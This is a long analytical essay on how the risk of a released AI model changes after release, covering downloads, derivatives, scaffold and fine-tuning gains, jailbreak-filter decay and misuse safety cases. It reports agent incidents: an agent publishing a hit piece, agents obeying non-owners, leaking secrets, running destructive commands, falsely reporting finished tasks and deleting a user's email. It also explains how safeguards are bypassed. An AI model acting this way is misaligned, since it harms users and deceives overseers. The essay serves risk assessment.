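Trišović reports that openness matters little to a model's lifespan once its release year is known. But 53 of the 55 models in the comparison by type had open weights, so it is still unclear whether open models outlast closed ones in research. The study is more useful for judging open models, since nearly all its evidence comes from them. But it includes no models from 2024 or later, so lifespans may not have kept shrinking by 23% a year.

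Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gives a much shorter figure of about six weeks for the average duration of "engagement" with an open model. The figure comes from *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), which measured comments and proposed changes on models' Hugging Face pages. The average was 43 days, and only 8.5% of the 1.1 million models in the data had any such activity.

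The six-week figure measures how long people talk about a model, which is weak evidence of how long they use it, because people can use a model without commenting on it. Choksi and colleagues found that many comments came from users having trouble running a model on their own computers. Those users might go quiet because they gave up, or because they solved the problem and have been running the model ever since.

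### Copies under other names

People can keep using a model's weights long after they stop downloading it under its original name. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on answers from its own R1 model. One of the results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, more than the 22.2 million for Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had 4.6 million. The download counts for the original models don't include downloads of these fine-tuned versions.

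The number of such derivatives is still growing. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's summer report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 4.7 times as many as for Llama (which implies about 32,000). People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. Fine-tuning can give old weights new abilities, and a new derivative shows that somebody was still working with those weights, but not that anyone uses the result. Of all the models on Hugging Face, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

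Volunteers also convert models into formats that run well on ordinary computers, usually without fine-tuning them. The summer report counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into one such format, GGUF, of which Qwen's developers published 54. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage models had over 22% of recent downloads. Lambert and Brand exclude these conversions from their count of derivatives so that popular small models don't inflate it. Someone who runs a volunteer's GGUF version of Llama may therefore add nothing to their figures for Llama's downloads or derivatives.

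A fresh upload can make an old model look new. Longpre and colleagues list the most downloaded models with a creation date between August 2024 and August 2025. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is second, and an archive copy of the same model is fifth. Together they had 3.5% of the group's downloads, more than the 2.8% for first-place DeepSeek-R1. The list includes Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the creation dates are those of the uploads, although the model was already about two years old.

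People can also use copies to get around a developer's access rules. Meta required people to request access to Llama 3 on Hugging Face and turned some down. Choksi and colleagues found users in the discussion threads directing one another to copies that other people had uploaded. Meta's records of approved users would not include anyone who followed that advice instead of getting approval.

Models inside products are even harder to count. If a company includes the weights in an app, its customers get them with the app instead of downloading them from Hugging Face. If the model runs entirely on a phone or another device, no hosting service receives the requests either. An update might replace the model after a few months, but a device that no longer gets updates could keep the same weights for as long as it works. The developer of the original model may not know the product exists, so it wouldn't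 know whom to contact if a later assessment revealed a problem.

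## What can an unchanged model do later that it could not do when tested?

A model can fail a task in its release tests and succeed months later with the same weights, because someone prompts it better, builds better software around it or pays for longer runs. On one set of puzzle games, changing the setup raised an OpenAI model's score from 63% to almost 100%. On hacking tasks, one model went from completing jobs that take a skilled person about 40 minutes to completing jobs that take about four hours when it was given a bigger budget. These gains matter most for risk when a harmful task was just beyond the model's ability during testing.

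A post-training enhancement is any technique that makes a model more capable after its main training run. Most of the common ones do not change the model's weights.

| Route | What someone changes | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompting | The text the model receives | Nothing |
| Scaffolds and tools | The software around the model | Nothing, unless someone also trains the model to use a tool |
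| More computation per question | How long the model may work | Nothing |
| Many attempts with selection | The number of answers and the way of choosing one | Nothing, though someone may train a second model to choose |
| Fine-tuning | The weights themselves | They change, so the result is a new model |

Users of an API model can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that as a service.

The easiest way to get better results from an unchanged model is to change the prompt, which can make the right answer much more likely. If a user asks for step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate results, and each one becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. The model can then build on a subtotal instead of having to produce the final number straight away. A few solved examples in the prompt can also help by showing the model what kind of answer the user wants.

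### How much is an enhancement worth?

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

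To calculate it, researchers take a model trained efficiently with compute *C* and measure its score with the enhancement. They then estimate *C′*, the compute needed to train a model of the same family to reach that score without the enhancement.

Compute-equivalent gain = *C′* ÷ *C*

One of the systems Davidson and colleagues examined is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, maths and dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute. Since Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than matching it, learning to use tools improved its scores on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

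Their survey covers over a dozen enhancements, including these:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
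| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4. Few organisations could afford that, but a small team could develop many of the techniques in the table.

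Some enhancements also work better together. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of more than 67 on maths tests. When researchers also had that model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, the gain was more than 2,000 on two maths tests. On broader science and engineering tests, the combined gain was only slightly larger than the gain from the cleaned text alone.

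A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute, because extra training tends to help with almost everything, while an enhancement often helps with only one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single figure, though they trust the general pattern.

The figures also come from older models. Developers now train step-by-step reasoning and tool use into many models before release, so part of the gain that used to come later is already present when testing starts. Better prompts may not give a model released in 2026 another 20-fold gain. More recent experiments, which run one model in different setups, are a better guide to how much gain remains.

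### One model, two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026 with two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model writes notes and carries forward only what it selects. The adapted one uses two features of OpenAI's API, one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and one that condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

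With the standard scaffold, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the adapted one it was 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model could do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
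| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depended heavily on the effort setting with the standard scaffold, but hardly at all with the adapted one. Oddly, with the standard scaffold the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. A tester who tried every effort level using only that scaffold would still have missed more than a third of what the model could do.

The better score also cost less to achieve, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. When both scaffolds solved a game at the same effort level, the adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens. People may therefore be able to get better results from a model without paying more.

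Other models show similar gaps. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*; repeated in Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Faisal also reports that the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with an adapted setup.

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day the model launched, so they show how much a setup can matter but not that anything changed after release. GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to an example of a late gain. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it under July 9, 2026, with 7.78%. On July 29, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a much higher score for the same model. The official scaffold had discarded the model's reasoning after every move.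 When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the older context, the model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI says the two settings tripled the model's score, which implies that it would have scored about 13% on the public games without them. This is a fairer comparison than the almost fivefold rise from 7.8% to 38.3%, because the 38.3% comes from the public games and the official 7.8% from a separate set.

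Outsiders can find such gains too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official test but cleared every level with a scaffold that Nvidia built. The article doesn't describe the scaffold or identify the games, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet told OpenAI that general settings available to every API user are acceptable, but scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format are not. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but an attacker has no reason to follow it and can fill a scaffold with everything known about the target. A purpose-built scaffold may therefore be a more realistic test of risk.

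ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third setup that let it run its own code. The model wrote a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict patrols, and finally a script to check its predictions against what happened. A scaffold's author therefore doesn't have to supply tools that the model can make itself. But a weaker model might write tools that don't work, so the same scaffold can help some models much more than others.

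### Longer runs

A scaffold can also let a model work longer on a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how models' success changes with the number of tokens they may use on a task. Models use those tokens to read, plan, run commands and fix mistakes.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models' success on tests of narrow hacking skills rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only with at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. On two sets of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

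AISI also measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes four times out of five. The budget made a large difference on the hacking tasks:

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times |
| The strongest models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times |

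AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the leading models' time horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, new models would take about 13 months (2.8 doublings) to achieve the sevenfold increase that the larger budget gave at once.

An ordinary criminal could afford the larger budget. At GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, which TNW gives as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 50 million tokens would cost between $500 and $2,500 before discounts. Allowing that many tokens per attempt costs testers much more than it costs someone with a single target, because testers have to run hundreds of tasks several times each.

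Long tasks suffer most from a small budget. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person would need, for its own hacking tasks and for software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The relationship follows a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with *a* between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

A task ten times as long takes between five and ten times as many tokens. If a test stops every run after the same number of tokens, it cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones risk assessors care about most. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

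But extra tokens have diminishing returns. In an earlier study of hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Each step therefore takes twice as much compute as the one before. OpenAI's o3 was an early example. In December 2024, Chollet announced in a post quoted by Willison (2024) that the model had scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test within the normal cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. The 11.8-point gain took about 7.4 doublings of compute, or one doubling for every 1.6 points.

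The same formula shows how a frozen model could improve without any new invention. If the price of running a model halves every year, someone who spends the same amount on each task can afford one more doubling each year, and the model's success rate rises by *b* points a year until it levels off. The provider of an API model could prevent this by not lowering its price, but the cost of running open weights falls as chips and software improve.

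### Many attempts

A user can also spend extra tokens on fresh attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. A test that ran the task five times would probably have recorded no successes.

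A user benefits from many answers only if they can recognise the right one. With code this is often easy, because the user can run each version and see which works. Someone writing an attack on a company's network could test each version on a copy of the software and keep the one that gets in. For a question about a disease or a new chemical, the user might need an expert or a laboratory to pick the right answer out of a hundred, and the 99 wrong answers would add to the work.

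The formula also assumes that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. If a model lacks a fact that the task depends on, every attempt will fail for the same reason, so a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. More attempts do not help on a task where *p* is zero.

### Fine-tuning a released file

With open weights, people can also change the model itself. One cheap method is distillation, which trains a model on answers written by a stronger one. Two projects from early 2025 showed how much distillation could improve models that other companies had already released.

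To make its distilled R1 models, DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. A team led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford used only 1,000 examples to make its model, s1. The team picked the questions, took worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had released about four months earlier. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, which would cost a few tens of dollars to rent, not counting the team's earlier experiments or the work of choosing the questions.

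| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples added | None | 1,000 | About 800,000 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 26.7% | 56.7% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 84.0% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 59.6% | 62.1% |

The first column is an exact "before" score only for s1, because DeepSeek started from a version of the Qwen model without the instruction training. The AIME has just 30 questions, and s1 answered nine more of them correctly than before. Still, both models improved on all three tests. DeepSeek's largest distilled Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 70.0% on the AIME.

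Part of s1's gain came from longer reasoning. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the team's software could add the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% with no further training.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason from its original training data and that their 1,000 examples brought the ability out. If so, an assessor who looked only at the original model's test scores would have badly underestimated the abilities it already had. Soon afterwards, the team replaced Gemini's solutions to the same 1,000 questions with R1's and got better results, which shows that an old model can improve again when a better teacher model is released.

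People have since combined fine-tuning with elaborate scaffolds. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes entries to the 2026 ARC Prize contest built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model on the contest's hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored the rest at lower precision, then trained it to recover what it had lost. The scaffold lets the model test guesses about a game's rules and keep files of what it has confirmed or ruled out and which scripts are worth reusing. One of the two entries selected for each contest also used weights from a further round of training.

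The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It ran for nine hours without an internet connection on a single workstation graphics card, which a small group could obtain. Frieder gives no score for the original model in a plain setup and attributes the result to a combination of many design choices, so nobody can say how much came from the scaffold and how much from the new weights.

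A developer's testers can't search as widely as contests like these. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two contests, and all the winning solutions are open source and run offline, so anyone can now start from them.

### Does a higher score mean a higher risk?

In the four-factor product, enhancements raise the chance that the model is capable enough, by an amount that depends on the harmful task. If a crime takes three hours of skilled work, raising a model's time horizon from 40 minutes to four hours would take it from usually failing to usually succeeding. If the crime takes three months, the same sixfold improvement would add almost nothing to the expected harm, because the model would still complete little of the work.

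The evidence that these gains carry over to dangerous tasks is strongest for hacking, because AISI measured hacking directly. The ARC-AGI-3 games are much less like real crime. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A scaffold that raises a model's score on them from 63% to 100% may do nothing to help it breach a company's defences or write a convincing fraudulent email.

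Some abilities hardly improve with extra effort. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model in AISI's study stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that agents gain most where they can check their own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or missing. If that is right, late gains should be larger for cybercrime than for biological weapons, where a check may take weeks in a laboratory. This is an inference, and better tools could weaken it. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that connected a language model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals, which is one way to give a model feedback from the physical world.

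Weaker models probably also have less room to improve after release. AISI found that newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones did. Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements work only on sufficiently large models, and that step-by-step reasoning helps larger models more. These findings somewhat reduce the concern about models that are already far behind the frontier when released. They are less reassuring about a model that was near the frontier, since the weaker of AISI's two examples improved almost as much as the stronger one, by a factor of six compared with seven.

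Another objection is that a late gain may only show that the first test was poor. GPT-5.6 Sol's extra points came from API settings that a more careful tester could have used from the start. AISI acknowledges that its tests understate what models can do because they use a 2.5-million-token limit and a simple scaffold. It kept the token limit because models tested without one succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. In cases like these, the original assessment understated the risk on the day it came out, and the remedy is better elicitation before release.

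That objection doesn't work for s1. Google released the Gemini model that supplied the solutions after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, so nobody could have run the same experiment when Qwen2.5 came out. A tester could have fine-tuned it on another model's answers and perhaps found part of the gain, but the rest depended on a teacher model that didn't exist yet. The reason for a gain makes no difference to a person facing an attack today, but it matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to do. More thorough testing at release can catch gains that are already possible, while only a later test can catch those that depend on something new.

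Published improvements can also be overstated. According to TNW, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told reporters that companies re-run evaluations under different conditions until the score goes up, a practice they call "benchmaxxing". If the highest score came from luck, users won't be able to repeat it. But if it came from a better setup, a risk assessor should want to know it, since attackers will also keep whatever works best.

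Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers keep a safety buffer by adding protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements. The experiments suggest that the buffer should be large for hacking, where changing the budget alone multiplied time horizons by six or seven. They provide much less evidence about how quickly a model would use up the buffer, because AISI varied the budget and ARC Prize varied the scaffold over a short period. To measure that, a developer would need to follow one model for a year or two after release, which neither experiment did.

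## How can risk change when the model's abilities do not?

A model can become more dangerous without gaining new abilities, as attackers learn to get past its safeguards and users connect it to more systems. It can also become less dangerous as its provider improves the filters around it and possible victims improve their defences. The clearest measurements are of safeguards. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed filter missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later, and that weekly updates prevented most of that increase.

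### Why do fixed safeguards get weaker?

Because a frozen model's weaknesses don't change, the stock of working attacks keeps growing as people find new ones. Once someone posts a working method online, others can use it without having to find it themselves. A provider can interrupt this growth by updating its filters, which are much cheaper to retrain than the model.

Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month and tested it on the rest. If that filter were a model's only safeguard, the rise in missed attacks from 0.2% to 5.5% would multiply the safeguard term in the four-factor product by about 27. They then retrained the filter every week, using its own earlier verdicts as labels and treating the language model behind it as fixed. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request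 in a thousand, weekly retraining cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%.

This self-training works only while new attacks resemble old ones. For completely new kinds, Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which tries a suspicious prompt on a model to see whether it produces harmful answers. It missed more attacks overall than the first detector but caught some that the first had missed. The exact rates probably don't apply to current systems, since the attacks date from 2023 and the team assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did know could look for weaknesses in it.

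Providers have also improved the safeguards on new models. According to Computer Weekly, the time testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers still found some way past every system, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The increase suggests that an old model with its original safeguards is an easier target than a new one, unless the provider puts newer filters around it. It doesn't show that one model's safeguards improve with age, because the testers were comparing different models.

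Nobody can force the users of an open-weight model to run a filter. Tse and colleagues point out that after release, the model's safety training is the only protection that still applies, and training on a few harmful examples can undo it. Most attackers don't need to do this themselves, because a skilled team can remove the refusals once and publish the result for people who don't know how to train a model. The developer can release a corrected version, but it protects only those who choose to switch.

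### From hours of attack to harm per year

A developer needs to know how much a weaker safeguard adds to the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues, shows one way to calculate this for a hypothetical AI assistant. The calculation covers novices with little relevant experience and a budget under $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

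The calculation has four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Hired attackers and members of the public, paid for successful attacks, try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how long each attacker takes. Whenever the system would have banned an account, the developer adds the time a novice would need to get another one.
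3. The developer combines the results into a curve, E(*r*), which gives the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.
4. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work with an unprotected assistant, and how long novices are willing to keep trying.

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If a novice makes *Q* requests per week, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks with an unprotected assistant and *r*/*Q* + E(*r*) weeks with a protected one. The chance of success is the same at both points:

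p_protected(*r*/*Q* + E(*r*)) = p_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

Annual harm is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ p(*t*) f(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, p(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and f(*t*) describes how long people keep trying. The developer runs the same calculation for a world without the assistant and subtracts the result, which leaves the harm the assistant adds.

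A hypothetical example shows why delay matters so much. A novice using an unprotected assistant has a 5% chance of success after ten weeks of work and no chance before then. Evading safeguards takes ten more weeks. Of 100 people who try each year, 40 would persist for 11 weeks but only 4 for 20. The protected assistant therefore leads to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 expected successes a year. If somebody publishes an attack that cuts the evasion time to one week, the total falls to 11 weeks and expected successes rise to 40 × 0.05 = 2. The risk is ten times as high, although the model, the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same.

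Clymer and colleagues also simulated how quickly such a change would take effect. In the simulation, novices start at random times after release, and the risk rises over many months before levelling off. At a chosen date, a general bypass makes the safeguards useless, and the risk climbs quickly to a higher level, where it stays. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices still have work to do after getting past the safeguards.

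The hypothetical developer uses those three months to respond. Its attackers keep testing throughout the assistant's deployment. They can spend months on one approach, follow social media and buy methods on the black market, as real attackers might. If the developer predicts from their results that the risk will pass the limit, it has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but it fits within the simulated three-month delay if the developer notices the bypass within two months. If the developer tested only every six months, a bypass that appeared just after a test could go unnoticed for six months and unrepaired for seven. The risk would then be above the limit for four months.

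Some assumptions in the simulation favor the developer. The number of attempts stays constant even after the bypass appears, though publicity might attract more people. The hypothetical developer also retrains both its filters and the assistant every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. With a frozen snapshot, a developer could update only the filters, so some attacks would probably keep working for longer. The argument also holds only if nobody outside the company can remove the safeguards, which isn't true of open-weight models.

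Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say this type of safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and that a month is too slow if an attacker can succeed in days. The three-month delay shows how a developer could choose a response time, but it isn't an estimate for any real model.

### More users and wider permissions

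A model can cause more accidents simply because more people use it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) gives the examples of bad health advice and responses that assist a suicide attempt. If one conversation in a million ends in serious harm, a service with 10 million conversations a month will have ten such cases, and one with a billion will have a thousand, even though the model is equally reliable in both.

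Wider permissions can make each mistake more harmful. A chatbot that writes something defamatory shows it to one user, who can ignore it, whereas an agent with its own blog can publish the same text.

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. Willison (2026) reported on February 12 that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to memory, messaging channels and tools, and lets it act on a schedule.

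The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had used existing models from several providers, switching between them so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh published the agent's instructions in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and found no sign of conventional jailbreaking. The instructions told the agent to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be an asshole. The operator said they had not ordered the post or read it before it was published.

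Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. In the first two cases, an existing model did harm through permissions that an ordinary chatbot doesn't have. Since the operator didn't name the models, nobody can check whether their release assessments considered anything similar.

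*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied the same software under more controlled conditions. The team set up six OpenClaw agents, four running the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run commands on a virtual machine and use chat channels and email. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The team documented eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One agent tried to protect a secret by disabling its own email program, without making sure that the secret was gone. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

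The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge an email. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study can't show how often such failures would occur in normal use. They also didn't run the same models without OpenClaw for comparison. But a model without access to an email account can't disable the account or leak its contents, so at least some of these harms required the new permissions.

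Other incidents followed as people gave OpenClaw more access. The AI Incident Database includes one reported by Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who said she had to run to her computer when an OpenClaw agent started deleting her email. It also describes add-ons that searched for users' private keys and sent them to outsiders. In July 2026, according to the database, suspected China-linked hackers used agents built on OpenClaw and another framework to break into Taiwanese government systems and take more than 2,564 personnel records. Taiwan confirmed an AI-assisted campaign from overseas but didn't attribute it to China. The database took these cases from news reports, so they show that such incidents can happen but not how common they are.

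A model's exposure can grow too quickly for any developer's scheduled tests to keep up. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, although Shambaugh cites an estimate that people posing as bots produced about half of its activity. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes estimating risk continually from how a system interacts with its surroundings, instead of relying on scheduled tests.

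### Do old models become less reliable?

A frozen model can also make more mistakes because its work gets harder. Developers often use one language model to judge other models' answers, for example during training or when picking the best of several attempts. Those models keep improving while the judge stays the same.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three different models as judges, each in three ways. They gave each judge a question with one right and one wrong answer, both written by the same model, and asked it to pick the right one. Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard maths problems. Others learned from the answers of newer, stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

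On the maths problems, all nine judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers. Part of that drop could be because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, so the team also compared old and new judges on the same new answers. The new judges did better every time, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so some of the loss came from outdated training. The new judges also handled older models' answers about as well as the old judges did, so a developer would usually lose little by replacing an old judge. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training.

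The judges in Singh and colleagues' experiments marked answers to maths and multiple-choice questions, not dangerous requests, but the result is still a reason to retest any frozen model that checks the work of newer ones. For example, an agent's operator may rely on an automatic reviewer whose accuracy nobody has measured since the agent was moved to a more capable model.

Research on how AI models age began before today's chatbots. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) reported that predictions got worse with age in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. They tested four standard methods for predicting numbers: a form of linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a simple neural network. The models forecast the weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each combination, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments,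 training the model on one year of data and testing it on later data.

Some models failed suddenly after performing well for a long time. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for about a year before it began to deteriorate, while the linear model stayed accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues concluded that changes in the data alone couldn't explain when a model would fail. But they tested no language models, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how often a frozen chatbot will get worse. A chatbot's answers about the latest version of a program go out of date, unlike its answers to arithmetic questions.

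Lower reliability can raise or lower risk. An outdated model is more likely to make a harmful mistake in ordinary work, but it is less useful to a criminal who needs current information, until someone connects it to a search engine.

### Other tools and better defences

Other tools can make a model's help more useful. A model may give correct instructions that a novice can't follow because one step needs expensive equipment. If the equipment becomes cheap, the same instructions become more dangerous. A second model can also supply a skill that the first one lacks. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can do more harm with two models than with either alone.

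New documents can also increase a model's risk. Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable protections for open weights, because users can't easily reactivate knowledge the model never had. But a user can supply the missing information in a document or through a search tool, and the model may be able to apply it. A dangerous scientific paper published two years after release could therefore weaken a protection that worked well in the original tests.

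Defences reduce risk by making the model's help less useful or a successful attack less damaging. For example, developers can patch software, and DNA suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences so that someone with a pathogen design can't easily buy the material. In the safety case's formula, such measures lower the chance of success or the damage *D*, but they don't change the time needed to get past the assistant's own safeguards.

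Stronger AI can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them, and open weights let them do this on their own machines. Tse and colleagues say that whether this lowers the overall risk depends on whether defenders adapt faster than capabilities improve and spread to attackers. The answer probably differs by type of harm. A software company can distribute a patch in days, though some customers will install it late or never. Screening DNA orders takes cooperation from many suppliers, and a buyer can look for one that doesn't check. An assessor therefore can't assume that an old model has become safer over time, and would have to find out which defences people have adopted.

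### When a newer model arrives

Newer models can reduce an old model's marginal risk without making it any safer, because criminals who use the old model could now get the same help elsewhere. Again with invented numbers:

| | At the old model's release | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes per year committed with the old model | 10 | 10 |
| Those that would have happened without it | 2 | 9 |
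| **Marginal risk, in crimes per year** | **8** | **1** |

The old model is involved in as many crimes as before, but its marginal risk has fallen because a newer model could replace it in most of them. The lower figure helps a provider decide whether to withdraw the old model, since withdrawal would now prevent only one crime a year. It is not evidence that the model is safe to use or that total harm has fallen.

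The result depends on the baseline, meaning the situation an assessor compares the model with. It could be a world without modern AI, the technology of a particular year, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which one they use. In the table, the marginal risk compared with a world without modern AI would still be 8 after two years if nothing else had changed.

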